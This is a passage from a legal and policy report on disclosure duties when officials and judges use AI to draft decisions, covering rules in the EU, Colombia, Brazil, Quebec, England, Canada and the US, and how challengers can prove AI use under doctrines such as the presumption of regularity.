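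But the voidness rule is unlikely to apply to decisions drafted by a language model. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council held that an authority relying on an algorithm alone must be able to explain in detail how it worked. It also ruled out relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the authority's control. A ministry could hardly explain a language model's billions of weights in such detail, so it would have good reason to have an official sign each decision. The decision would then not be fully automated, and a missing notice would not void it.

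Canada's directive applies more broadly, because it covers technology that only assists an official. But the department decides whether a tool assists with the decision. IRCC says generative AI plays no part in deciding applications, and on that view the department would not have to give notice when a model drafts the reasons. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive, can take measures against a department that breaks it, but the directive does not say that a breach invalidates the decision.

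The US federal government has narrowed its disclosure rules. In 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to notify people when AI meaningfully influenced an adverse decision about them, such as a denial of benefits. A replacement memo dropped that requirement in April 2025. Agencies must still offer a human review or appeal when they use "high-impact" AI, but people who do not know that AI was involved are unlikely to ask for one. AI counts as high-impact only if its output is a principal basis for the decision, and an agency could deny that it was if the model only wrote up an official's conclusion.

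Kentucky's law covers AI that produces material people use to inform a decision, so it applies to summaries as well as drafts. California's Generative AI Accountability Act requires state agencies that use generative AI to communicate directly with people about services and benefits to include a disclaimer and directions for reaching a human employee. It is debatable whether a letter signed by an official counts as such a communication.

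### Article 50(4) and the meaning of human review

The duty to label AI text in Article 50(4) applies only to published text, so it does not cover most official letters. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) treat text as published only if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. They exclude private correspondence, including correspondence for professional purposes. A refusal that a ministry sends to one applicant would therefore need no label, even if nobody had read it first.

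A judgment on a court's website is a less clear case. Anyone can read it, and the guidelines list the administration of justice among matters of public interest. But a court could argue that it publishes judgments mainly to decide cases and record the law, rather than to inform the public. The guidelines do not mention judgments as an example of text that is covered or of text that is not.

Even if the duty applies, the authority need not label a text that someone has reviewed or exercised editorial control over, provided a person or body takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the Commission's strict reading of "review", the reviewer must know the subject, examine the substance and at least check the facts. Correcting grammar or giving cursory approval is not enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to reformulate the text after sign-off, as Stephenson Harwood's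 *EU AI Act update* also notes.

A judge who checked every line of an AI draft would pass this test and would not have to label the text, while one who copied invented cases without looking them up would fail it. A label would therefore be useful to readers, because it would mean that nobody had properly checked the text. But an authority that skips the review is unlikely to label the text, and outsiders cannot see whether the review took place.

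Anyone can complain to the national authority that supervises the Act. Fines can reach €15 million, though each member state decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission approved the content of the guidelines in July, but they would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, according to its covering note (European Commission, 2026).

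### The letter that an official signs

Many disclosure rules apply only to "solely automated" decisions, including the GDPR's duty to tell people about automated decisions and the French voidness rule. The test in Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". If a model drafts a refusal from an officer's notes and the officer reads it quickly and signs, the signature is at least an initial reason to treat the decision as outside these rules. The person affected can argue that the signature was a formality, relying in the EU on the SCHUFA ruling, but must then show how little the officer did.

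If a disclosure duty applies only to decisions "substantially generated" by AI, people can still dispute whether a letter meets that test. A department could reasonably claim that it does not if the officer rewrote a third of the draft, or if the model wrote only the two paragraphs about the applicant in a letter otherwise made of templates, even though those two paragraphs may contain all the reasons that matter. The model could also have influenced the officer's view by summarising the file, without any of its words appearing in the letter.

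The officer who decides whether AI use must be disclosed is also the one whose use would be revealed. An officer who used a chatbot despite a ban is therefore unlikely to decide that a letter needs a notice.

Kentucky avoids many of these disputes by covering any process that informs a decision. But with a trigger that wide, an agency could print the same disclaimer on every letter. Someone who read "We may use AI in preparing decisions" would not learn what happened to their own file, and after a few months most people would stop reading the disclaimer. A broad trigger therefore needs a rule about what the disclaimer must contain, and the most detailed one comes from a court system.

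### Colombia's rule for judges

In 2023 a Colombian judge deciding a dispute about fees for an autistic child's healthcare volunteered that he had used ChatGPT. The Corte Constitucional (Constitutional Court) reviewed his ruling in *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024) to establish whether a judge or a machine had decided the case. It let the ruling stand because he had reached and justified his decision before he consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers Colombia's courts.

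The Court seems to have taken that sequence largely from the ruling, where the legal reasoning comes before the questions and answers. This is weak evidence, since a judge could consult a chatbot first and place its answers last. Without the judge's prompts, however, the Court would have had even less evidence.

It still criticised him for disclosing too little. Naming the tool and copying out the exchange was not enough. A judge who uses AI must:

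- tell the parties;
- explain why they are competent to use the tool;
- describe how it works and where it is weak;
- give complete and comprehensible reasons for anything that rests on it;
- reveal the data used and their place in the decision;
- justify the need for AI at all.

In the Court's view, a judge who conceals AI use breaches a legal duty because the parties lose an effective chance to contest it. A ruling that AI made without a judge's own assessment would be invalid.

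Binding rules followed in December 2024, when the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura's *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024) required judges and court staff to expressly report their use of generative AI. When that use affects a substantive decision, they must record the tool, model, company, date, purpose and prompts in the file or the decision. They must also confirm that they read and accepted the terms of use, and mark the text that the tool produced, for example with italics or quotation marks. All of this can go in a footnote or annex.

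The disclaimer on Adé's letter seems to give little information by comparison. A Colombian-style statement would have included the prompt and put the electrical duties in italics if a model had written them, so she could have traced the error without the department's logs.

The rule still depends on judges' honesty. A judge can leave out a prompt, and the agreement neither sets a specific penalty for this nor voids an unmarked ruling.

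### Brazil, Quebec, England and the US federal courts

| Court system | Statement in the judgment | Internal record |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Required, though it may go in the file or an annex | The same statement |
| Brazil | Optional | Required, automatic |
| Quebec | Not required | Not required; a voluntary checklist mentions keeping a trace |
| England and Wales | Not required | Not required |
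| US federal courts, interim guidance | Not required; users should consider it | Not required |

In Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audit. These rules come from Resolution 615/2025 of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the country's courts. The CNJ also publishes a catalogue of the AI systems that courts use, and the bar, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit reports. The losing party does not find out from any of these measures whether AI helped write the judgment in their case.

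The record of AI use has two gaps. Where a court offers no suitable tool of its own, a judge may sign up privately for a commercial one. The court's system would not normally record that conversation, so the judge has to report the use instead. And when courts buy AI systems, the contract must allow for privacy features such as deleting prompts or not storing them. An auditor might then learn that a judge used AI on a ruling but not what the judge asked.

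In *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* (2026), Ana Amelia Menna Barreto, a lawyer who chairs the AI committee of the Brazilian Lawyers' Institute, reads the resolution as imposing no sanction on a judge, even if nobody reviewed the AI's text. She writes that a prompt left in a ruling would bring nothing worse than embarrassment. In the Payalef case in Argentina, however, a court annulled a conviction because of a similar slip.

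The system has taken time to put into practice. In November 2025, some months after the resolution, the CNJ's AI committee asked courts to list their AI projects within ten days and checked on a proposal for guidance about prompts (CNJ, 2025).

Quebec's four levels of court adopted common guidelines dated 31 August 2026. In the press release, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 2026), the chief judges promise to regulate AI use rigorously, but the release describes the guidelines as recommendations. The guidelines do not require judges to tell the parties when they use AI. An optional checklist invites judges to ask whether they have kept a record of their own prior analysis, and whether they could defend their use of AI if it were disclosed. Kyla Lee objects that lawyers must now check every citation themselves, when a line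 in the judgment disclosing AI use could have shown them where to look.

Quebec's guidelines for judges are stricter on drafting than most accounts of them. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), a Canadian Press report, lists rephrasing text that a judge has already written among the permitted uses, as does Lee. But the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* exclude draft judgments from this permission and advise judges not to give them to an AI tool for any purpose. A judge who had ChatGPT polish the reasons, not just write them, would therefore depart from the guidelines.

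A convincing watermark result in the legal analysis of a Quebec judgment would point to a departure from the guidance on AI use, whether the model wrote the passage or only improved it. The same result in the account of the facts would prove much less, because a judge is allowed to start from a purely descriptive AI summary after checking it against the source.

Under England's judicial guidance, last revised in October 2025, judges are personally responsible for what they issue in their own name and generally need not describe their research or preparatory work. Some disclose their use of AI anyway. In 2025 a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, stated in *VP Evans v HMRC* that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries and had not used AI for legal research. The statement is short but specific enough to show that his use of AI fell between searching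 and drafting.

The administrative office of the US federal courts circulated interim guidance in July 2025. It warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, makes users responsible for checking AI output, and encourages them to consider whether to disclose using it. Judges Wingate and Neals explained what had happened in their chambers only after a senator asked.

Courts have been more willing to make rules on AI use for others than for themselves. Canadian Lawyer counted 21 Canadian courts with guidelines on generative AI for lawyers and litigants, while only three told the magazine they had rules for law clerks. The Federal Court, which hears challenges to visa refusals, requires parties to declare AI-generated content in their filings. It has said it will not use AI to make rulings without first consulting the public.

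### Registers with missing entries

Britain created a register so that the public could see which algorithms affect them. The government made the transparency standard compulsory for central departments in 2024, by policy rather than statute. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

The Home Office's tools for summarising asylum interviews and searching country policy should be clear candidates for the register, but neither had an entry in June 2026, according to Alsherif and Deen. They add that the Home Office confirmed to Parliament that it did not follow the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's guide for departments, and referred to the projects' status as pilots. The Playbook came out in February 2025, before either tool was fully in use.

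American inventories have similar gaps. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the lists that agencies must publish of their AI uses. Twenty of 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five supplied complete information about each. The other 15 left out required details or entered inaccurate ones. The audit predates the current rules, so it does not cover the latest lists.

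Even complete lists would be of limited use to an individual, because they record systems, not decisions. If an agency lists a chatbot that all its staff can use, an applicant learns only that the official could have used it. The absence of an entry is almost no evidence that a tool wasn't used, given how many entries have been missing. A register is most useful for making an information request, because the requester can name the tool.

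### The legal opinion on the asylum tools

According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), the Home Office said it would not tell claimants when it used the AI tools in their cases.

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, an 84-page opinion by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Its central claim is that asylum seekers have a common-law right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claims and how, and to see the summaries the AI produces. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes the opinion's conclusion that the Home Office's present silence "is likely to be unlawful".

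The barristers argue that because the tools write new text for the caseworker instead of indexing the existing text, they can leave out a fact that would have won the case. The consequences of a mistake, they say, are as grave as any in administrative law. They think the right is strongest for the summarisation tool because the person who gave an interview is best able to spot an error in a summary of it.

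They add other possible grounds of challenge. A caseworker who reads only the summary may fail to consider relevant evidence, or may rest the decision on a material error of fact. This risk is more than theoretical, since 9 per cent of the summaries in the pilot were unusable. The department may also have failed in its *Tameside* duty, named after a 1976 case, to make reasonable inquiries before acting, for instance into how the tools affect decisions and whether they are biased. It had also published no equality impact assessment. The minister, Norris, told Parliament in April that the department had completed one for each tool before the pilots and intended to publish an updated version once both were in operation.

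The opinion is advice that a campaign group commissioned, and a court might disagree with it. The Home Office's best argument against having to tell applicants about the AI would be that officials have always prepared notes and summaries for one another, and fairness does not ordinarily require a department to show these to the applicant. The barristers would have to reply that a summary of the claimant's own testimony, written by a system with a known error rate, differs from a colleague's briefing note. That reply seems persuasive for the interview summaries but weaker for the policy search tool, because a claimant can already challenge the country evidence in the refusal letter, as the Moroccan woman did.

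Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* reports the department's public response, in which a spokesperson said that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that it would support trained officials in making faster, high-quality decisions. This did not address the barristers' objection that a caseworker can decide a claim personally and still rely on a faulty summary that the claimant has never seen.

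Open Rights Group says in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* that the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges". A claimant who brought one would have an unusual advantage, because the Home Office already admits that the tools exist and that it does not tell people about them. The court could rule on the duty to disclose without first deciding whether a caseworker used AI in a particular way.

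### Rates of disclosure in other writing

No study measures how often officials obey a duty to disclose AI drafting, but researchers have measured compliance among other professionals. In 2025 the American Association for Cancer Research ran the AI detector Pangram on manuscripts submitted to its journals, which ask authors to declare AI use. Pangram found AI text in about 23 per cent of abstracts from 2024, and fewer than a quarter of those authors had declared it.

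If those proportions held for a department's letters, the absence of a notice would be weak evidence that an official had written a letter without AI. A reader who put the chance of AI text at 23 per cent before looking for a notice should still put it at about 18 per cent after finding none.

Other studies found even less disclosure. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, searched the full text of about 75,000 scientific papers from 2023 onwards and found 76 that disclosed AI use. This figure does not show how many authors broke the rules, because many of the others may not have used AI, or may have used it in ways their journal did not ask them to report. In a 2025 study of American newspapers, Jenna Russell and colleagues checked by hand 100 articles that Pangram had flagged and found that five disclosed AI use, though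 not every newspaper required disclosure.

Some lawyers and litigants also ignored the Canadian Federal Court's requirement to declare AI use. According to *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024), the court knew this ten months after introducing the requirement, but not how many people were ignoring it, and its judges made videos explaining how to comply.

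Officials could be either more or less likely than authors and litigants to disclose AI use. An author or litigant has something to gain personally from hiding it, while an official who uses an approved tool may not. A department can also build the notice into its software so that nobody has to remember it. But journals and courts have an outsider reading each text, while a visa officer's letter usually goes straight to the applicant.

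### What judges report about themselves

Anonymous surveys give some idea of how much AI use judges do not disclose. Most of the US federal judges who answered the Northwestern survey had used AI in their work. In Colombia, according to the preamble to the Judicature Council's rules, about 30 per cent of the judicial staff who answered a July 2024 survey had used AI in their work, mostly commercial or free generative tools, and nearly 92 per cent wanted guidelines. A UNESCO survey published in 2024 received replies from 563 judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in 96 countries. Some 44 per cent had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent said that their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

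People interested in AI are probably more likely to answer these surveys, which, like the Northwestern one, cover far more than drafting. But the surveys show that judges were using AI before their courts had rules on disclosure.

By 2024 several judges of the Superior Court of Québec were already using AI tools personally, without oversight, according to the court's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). The court responded with a supervised trial from December 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-two volunteers took part, about 11 per cent of the bench, according to its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Even so, the August guidelines describe the courts as having no authorised tool, so any judge who uses AI now is using a product the courts have not approved.

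A judge may also fail to disclose AI use because they do not know about it, whether the use was their own or their staff's. The Canadian Judicial Council (2024) warned that some judges may be using generative AI without realising it. Judge Willie Epps of Missouri told a conference in autumn 2026 that he now reads his law clerks' drafts far more critically because they use AI (Pemberton, 2026, *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*). A disclosure duty that binds only the judge who signs would not cover a clerk who used AI without telling the judge. Arizona has recently surveyed its trial and appeal judges to find out how they use AI and what guidance they need.

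### The price of admitting it

Experiments suggest that people who stay silent about using AI are responding to a real incentive. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds, that did or did not disclose using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed it. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, and neither did making disclosure compulsory. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among participants with favourable attitudes to technology.

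Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than after an admission. Whether concealment preserves more trust than disclosure therefore depends on the chance of exposure. If exposure reduced trust in an authority twice as much as an admission, concealment would lose less trust on average whenever that chance was below one half. The chance is far lower than that for an AI draft without invented cases or leftover prompts.

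None of those 13 experiments involved a court or a visa office. Research on legal decisions points in a similar direction, but it mostly concerns AI that makes decisions rather than drafts them. Two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than the same proceedings before a human. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave reasons that people could follow.

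*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) used two scenarios, a visa refusal and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining how the algorithm had reached its result did more for trust than making the algorithm open to inspection, and some of the added trust was in the human official. The effects differed between the two scenarios. Participants in such studies read about an imaginary refusal, and someone who has lost a job or a home over a real one may react differently.

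The experiments are evidence against the bare disclaimer, which admits AI use but explains nothing. An authority that uses one probably loses trust without gaining the benefit of an explanation. Stating which task the model did and how the officer checked its work might be better, though none of these studies tested such a statement on an official letter.

Admitting AI use can also bring legal scrutiny. Colombia's Constitutional Court examined the methods of the judge who published his prompts and found his disclosure incomplete. Officials and judges who don't disclose AI use, and whose text contains no obvious error, are seldom questioned.

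## Who must prove AI use under present law

If an authority does not say whether it used AI, anyone who objects must prove that it did. Courts in Canada, Britain and the United States presume that officials did their job properly, and they seldom let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. Both rules long predate computers, and judges have so far applied them to software with little change.

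### The presumption of regularity

Gavoor and Platt's *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* (2022) traces the presumption to English common law. In a 1789 case about the killing of a parish constable, the prosecution had to show that he died while carrying out his duties, but not that the parish had properly elected him, because witnesses said people generally knew him as the constable. For a long time, courts mostly used the presumption to fill small gaps like this in proof about formalities.

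The leading American case is *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). The US government had seized German chemical patents during the First World War and later sold them to a company created to license them to American industry. It then sued to undo the sale, arguing that Frank Polk, the State Department official who authorised it, had been misled and had not known the material facts. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted the lower courts' finding that there had been no deception. It added that judges presume officials have properly discharged their duties "in the absence of clear evidence to the contrary", and so presumed that Polk had known the facts.

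By the same reasoning, a court would presume that an officer who signed a chatbot's draft knew what was in the applicant's file. If the department bans AI drafting, the court would also presume that the officer obeyed the ban.

The usual justification is practical. The presumption stops small errors from paralysing the government and lets decision-makers rely on staff to manage long records (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2025). Courts also reason from experience that most officials act lawfully most of the time.

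In *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Arvind Salem argues that the safeguards that keep officials honest, such as oaths of office and whistleblower protection, have no equivalent for a model. A government lawyer could reply that the presumption covers the signing officer, who did take an oath. That reply is good if the officer read and corrected the draft, but the parties usually disagree about whether the officer did so.

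Gavoor and Platt count at least fourteen different uses of the presumption in American courts. They would confine it to routine formalities and generally deny it to employees who are not "officers of the United States", a constitutional category of more senior officials. They would let a challenger rebut it on the balance of probabilities, instead of requiring the "clear evidence" mentioned in *Chemical Foundation*. The Supreme Court has not adopted these limits. If it did, many of the staff who write benefit denials would probably lose the presumption's protection.

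Canadian courts also presume that an official considered all the evidence. In *Mehrara*, the applicants asked the Federal Court of Canada (2024) to drop this presumption whenever an officer had used Chinook, because a tool that organises and summarises a file makes it more likely that the officer never saw the rest of the file. Justice Battista refused because officials would otherwise have to list and analyse every piece of evidence. He added that a challenger can rebut the presumption fairly easily if the evidence was important, because the reasons will show whether the officer dealt with it.

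### Asking the official

*United States v. Morgan* (1941), a U.S. Supreme Court decision, is the main obstacle in American courts to asking officials under oath whether they used AI. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents challenged his order. In 1936 the Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, though competent subordinates may sift and analyse it. The agents later questioned the Secretary in court about how much of the record he had read and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court held that he should never have been questioned about this, comparing him to a judge, who could not be questioned that way.

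An AI summary does much the same work as those subordinates. If a court accepted the comparison, an official could rely on the summary, and the person affected could not ask whether the official had read anything else.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) set out when a court may question officials about how they reached a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal funding for a road through a Memphis park without making formal findings, and local residents and conservation groups challenged the approval. The Court said that a trial judge could require the officials involved to testify, since there might be no other way to learn their reasons. But if officials recorded their findings at the time, the challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a court may question them.

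Most refusals come with written reasons, so the stricter test would normally apply to them. Showing that a letter sounds like ChatGPT would not be enough to meet it. A reference to an invented document in the reasons would be stronger evidence, but the agency could attribute it to carelessness rather than bad faith.

The challengers succeeded in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), where the Supreme Court held that the Commerce Secretary's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census was contrived. The Secretary, Wilbur Ross, had said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question from the start and that his own staff had prompted the Justice Department to request it. The Court thought the trial judge had allowed the challengers to gather evidence from outside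 the official record too early, but that the documents had since justified doing so.

Salem compares AI-assisted decisions to this kind of pretext, because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its answer. The comparison also fits an officer who refuses an application on a hunch and then has a chatbot supply respectable grounds, but not one who already held those grounds and wanted help with the wording. A challenger would need the prompt, or something like Ross's internal documents, to tell the two apart.

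American judges have recently become more willing to question the government's explanations. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted more than 35 cases by September 2025 in which courts had distrusted the government's information or statements. Its *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* put the count at 90 by March 2026. In one case, a judge did not accept that a mass layoff at the Department of Education was meant to improve efficiency, because officials had said publicly that they wanted to close the department. The judge ordered limited discovery into the real reason.

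In 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook*, a case about the president's power to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The majority repeated a line from the census case that judges need not "exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* reads the ruling as support for the sceptical lower courts, but acknowledges that the Court may only have wanted a serious reason for the removal.

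The trend probably does little to help a person with one refusal letter. In the layoff case, the evidence came from officials' public statements, and officials don't publicly explain individual benefit refusals. The plaintiffs in the humanities-grants case did obtain the ChatGPT prompts, but they were challenging more than a thousand cancellations on constitutional grounds.

### Deliberative secrecy in Canada

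Canada reaches a similar result through deliberative secrecy. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 1992 that administrative tribunals have less deliberative secrecy than judges do. A challenger can overcome a tribunal's secrecy by showing valid reasons to believe the process was unfair.

*Ellis-Don* (2001) shows how hard it is to find those reasons. A construction company obtained a labour board's draft decision in its favour, but the final decision went the other way after the panel had discussed the case with the full board. The company suspected that the full board had interfered with the panel's findings of fact, which would have been unfair, and wanted to question the officials involved. The Supreme Court refused, holding that a change between the draft and the final decision was not enough to rebut the presumption of regularity. It admitted that secrecy makes such challenges harder to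 prove.

An applicant who obtained a chatbot's draft of their refusal might have better evidence than this company did, because officials may lawfully change their minds but may not hand the decision to someone else. The applicant would still have to show that the officer adopted the draft without exercising any judgement.

In *Mehrara* the applicants wanted the officer's working notes, which a Chinook manual compares to sticky notes. Justice Battista considered an officer's thoughts along the way "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all" to whether the final reasons were sound, and thought judicial review would become unworkable if courts had to examine them. The applicants had not applied for an order to produce the records because the department deleted Chinook's material every day, leaving nothing to produce.

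Justice Battista said the deletion "may not reflect best practice". He wrote that if a production order turns up nothing, a court should address the gap when it decides whether the department has justified its decision. He did not have to do so because he considered the missing material irrelevant to the error in the case. A future applicant who can show that an AI summary mattered could ask a court to hold the summary's absence against the department. Administrative Law Matters reported no known Canadian case in which the reasons themselves had given a court grounds to order more disclosure about the technology. It recommends that critics of official software focus on access requests and new legislation.

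### Why judges are harder to question

A judge's ruling is even more protected. An agency usually has to give the reviewing court the record on which it based its decision, but a judgment has no equivalent file. The court's record contains what the parties filed and what happened at the hearing, but not the law clerks' notes and drafts.

Judicial independence is the main reason for the difference. A Canadian court wrongly convicted Donald Marshall of murder, and the appeal judges who later acquitted him partly blamed him for the conviction. A public inquiry wanted to question those judges, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1989 that nobody could compel them to explain how they had reached their decision. If governments could summon judges to justify their rulings, judges might start writing rulings they could comfortably defend.

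The losing party can appeal, but an appeal court examines the ruling, not how the judge produced it. A judicial conduct body can ask a judge about AI use, though its inquiry is disciplinary and does not normally change the result of the case. In *FJL v TGO*, the appeal judge suspected AI use but had no account from the acting judge and saw no proper way to ask him for one.

These protections developed when the only hidden contributors were clerks and colleagues who worked for the court. A judge could now claim the same secrecy for a conversation with a commercial chatbot. That claim would be weaker, because the judge has already shared the material with a company outside the court. None of the rulings on AI-drafted judgments described so far addresses it.

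### Suspicion about software

In *Espinosa Cotacachi v. Canada* (2024 FC 2081), a woman whom IRCC had refused an open work permit inferred that Chinook and AI had done the work, because the officer had given her and her relatives very similar reasons and, she thought, had decided too quickly. As Marco Falco of the law firm Torkin Manes recounts in *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*, the Federal Court replied that the family had relied on the same supporting documents, so different reasons would have been more worrying. Nothing in the evidence showed that Chinook had replaced the officer.

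Pal Pjetracaj, an Albanian who wanted to visit his son and first grandchild, lost a similar argument in January 2025. The officer's notes stated that Chinook had helped process the file, but the only support for his claim that it had made the decision was a few pages of a conference paper. According to the Federal Court of Canada (2025), the paper appeared to concern a 2018 pilot project for applications from China and India, and it stated that there were "no auto-refusals". Justice Go declined to admit the paper and found that the refusal rested on specific evidence, including a $10,000 deposit made the day before the bank statement.

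Justice Go wrote that using Chinook does not make a decision unfair or unreasonable "in itself and without clear evidence". Falco suggests that Canadian courts may be developing a higher standard of proof for AI use. *Pjetracaj* only weakly supports this, because the applicant had no admissible evidence and would have lost under any standard. But the phrase could become a real obstacle if later judges repeat it in closer cases.

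Judges' conclusions about Chinook also do not all carry over to language models, because Chinook's functions are limited. Justice Battista treated the tool's records as irrelevant partly because Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", does not add outside information or recharacterise the evidence. A language model that summarises a file reworks the evidence. If a model supplied the electrician's duties in Adé's letter, it also added information from outside her application. An applicant who can prove that an officer used a language model therefore has a good argument that *Mehrara* does not settle what the department must disclose.

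*LaPaglia v. Valve* might have produced a US ruling on how to prove AI use, but it ended on a technicality. John LaPaglia had lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the video game store Steam. He asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, arguing that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued the award 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays. LaPaglia alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and had said he wanted to finish before a trip.

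LaPaglia's main evidence was a set of uncited statements that neither side had put before the arbitrator. One was that the gaming platform Roblox offers "more mature content like horror elements". LaPaglia called this untrue, saying Roblox is a children's game, but the platform hosts many horror games made by its users. An arbitrator could have known that or looked it up. It may be improper to decide a case on facts the parties had no chance to answer, but doing so is weak evidence of AI use.

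Valve replied that the only real evidence was ChatGPT's opinion of one paragraph. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourced His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) reports that Valve also said another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer for AI-fabricated citations. LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it. On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition without considering who had used AI, because the dispute involved less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear this type of case.

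The Quebec court in *ARIHQ* did reach that question in 2026 and found AI use on the evidence of invented authorities alone. Rulings against public bodies remain scarce. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 559 US federal opinions in disputes involving AI. Excluding cases about AI in legal proceedings, government bodies made up only about 7 per cent of defendants.

### Where the authority has to explain itself

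English courts seldom order an authority to hand over documents in judicial review. Instead, the authority must give the court a full and accurate account of the relevant facts, including those that damage its case. This duty of candour already applies when the authority answers the claimant's formal letter before proceedings. If the authority leaves the court without an explanation, the judge may draw an adverse inference, concluding that the missing evidence would have hurt the authority.

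A claimant in England who argues that a caseworker overlooked evidence by relying on an AI summary could expect the Home Office to say whether the caseworker had one. She would not first have to prove that the summary existed, but she would need an arguable case to get past the permission stage.

The duty works only if the department is honest and its lawyers question the right person. In 2020 the Home Office secretly seized the phones of everyone who arrived by small boat, and at first told claimants that it had no such policy. An officer who used a chatbot on a personal phone could similarly mislead the department's own lawyers. The full duty applies in judicial review, but most people refused asylum appeal to a tribunal, where the Home Office has narrower obligations. The Moroccan woman's case was one of these appeals, and the department produced its internal note late.

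Administrative courts in France and Germany can investigate the facts themselves. German courts must do so on their own initiative, and the authority must normally hand over its file. In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, treated a complaint as proved in 1954 after the government did not produce files the judges had requested. Five candidates for the national school of administration had complained that the government barred them from the entrance examination for suspected communist views, and the judges had asked for its files on them.

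A French applicant who raised a serious suspicion of AI drafting could ask a court to order the production of prompts and logs. But the court can order the production only of records that exist, and the officer may never have put the prompt on file. In Germany, if the facts remain unclear after the court's inquiries, the party that would benefit from proving them usually loses, so the claimant may still bear the risk that AI use can't be proved.

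Under EU data protection law, people have a right to information without first going to court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or the court, which would decide what she could see.

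This right is hard to use against an AI-drafted refusal because it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Under the SCHUFA ruling, these include an automated result on which a human draws strongly, so a claimant can rely on the right if the officer merely followed a model's recommendation. If the officer decided and the model supplied only the wording, the right does not apply, and it is the authority that knows which of these happened. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will also let people ask what part such a system played, even where an official made the decision.

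### Winning without proof of AI use

Many people who suspect that software helped make a decision win by challenging the reasons given for it instead. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, observes that broad objections to automation have generally failed in Canada, while challenges to specific defects in the reasoning have done better. Karas and Asadi describe two successful challenges from 2023. In *Safarian*, a study permit refusal consisted largely of stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The judge said that stock phrases are not improper in themselves, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In *Khosravi*, the officer had not properly answered the applicant's explanation of her study plan. The same judge noted that Chinook had helped to process the file, but did not find that it had caused the failure.

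The Moroccan ruling suggests that a challenger can contest a decision without proving AI use if the decision cites a false source. The challenger only needs to show that the cited document does not exist, and the authority cannot answer by denying that it used AI.

This route does not help a person whose letter contains no visible mistake. An AI summary may have left out the strongest part of an asylum claim, and the reasons may then deal competently with the rest. The claimant could point to the missing evidence if she noticed the gap, but a court may presume that the caseworker considered it and found it unimportant. People who complain that nobody exercised any judgement have even less to point to. In arbitration, an ordinary mistake may not be a ground for annulment, so the applicants in *ARIHQ* had to prove the delegation to AI.

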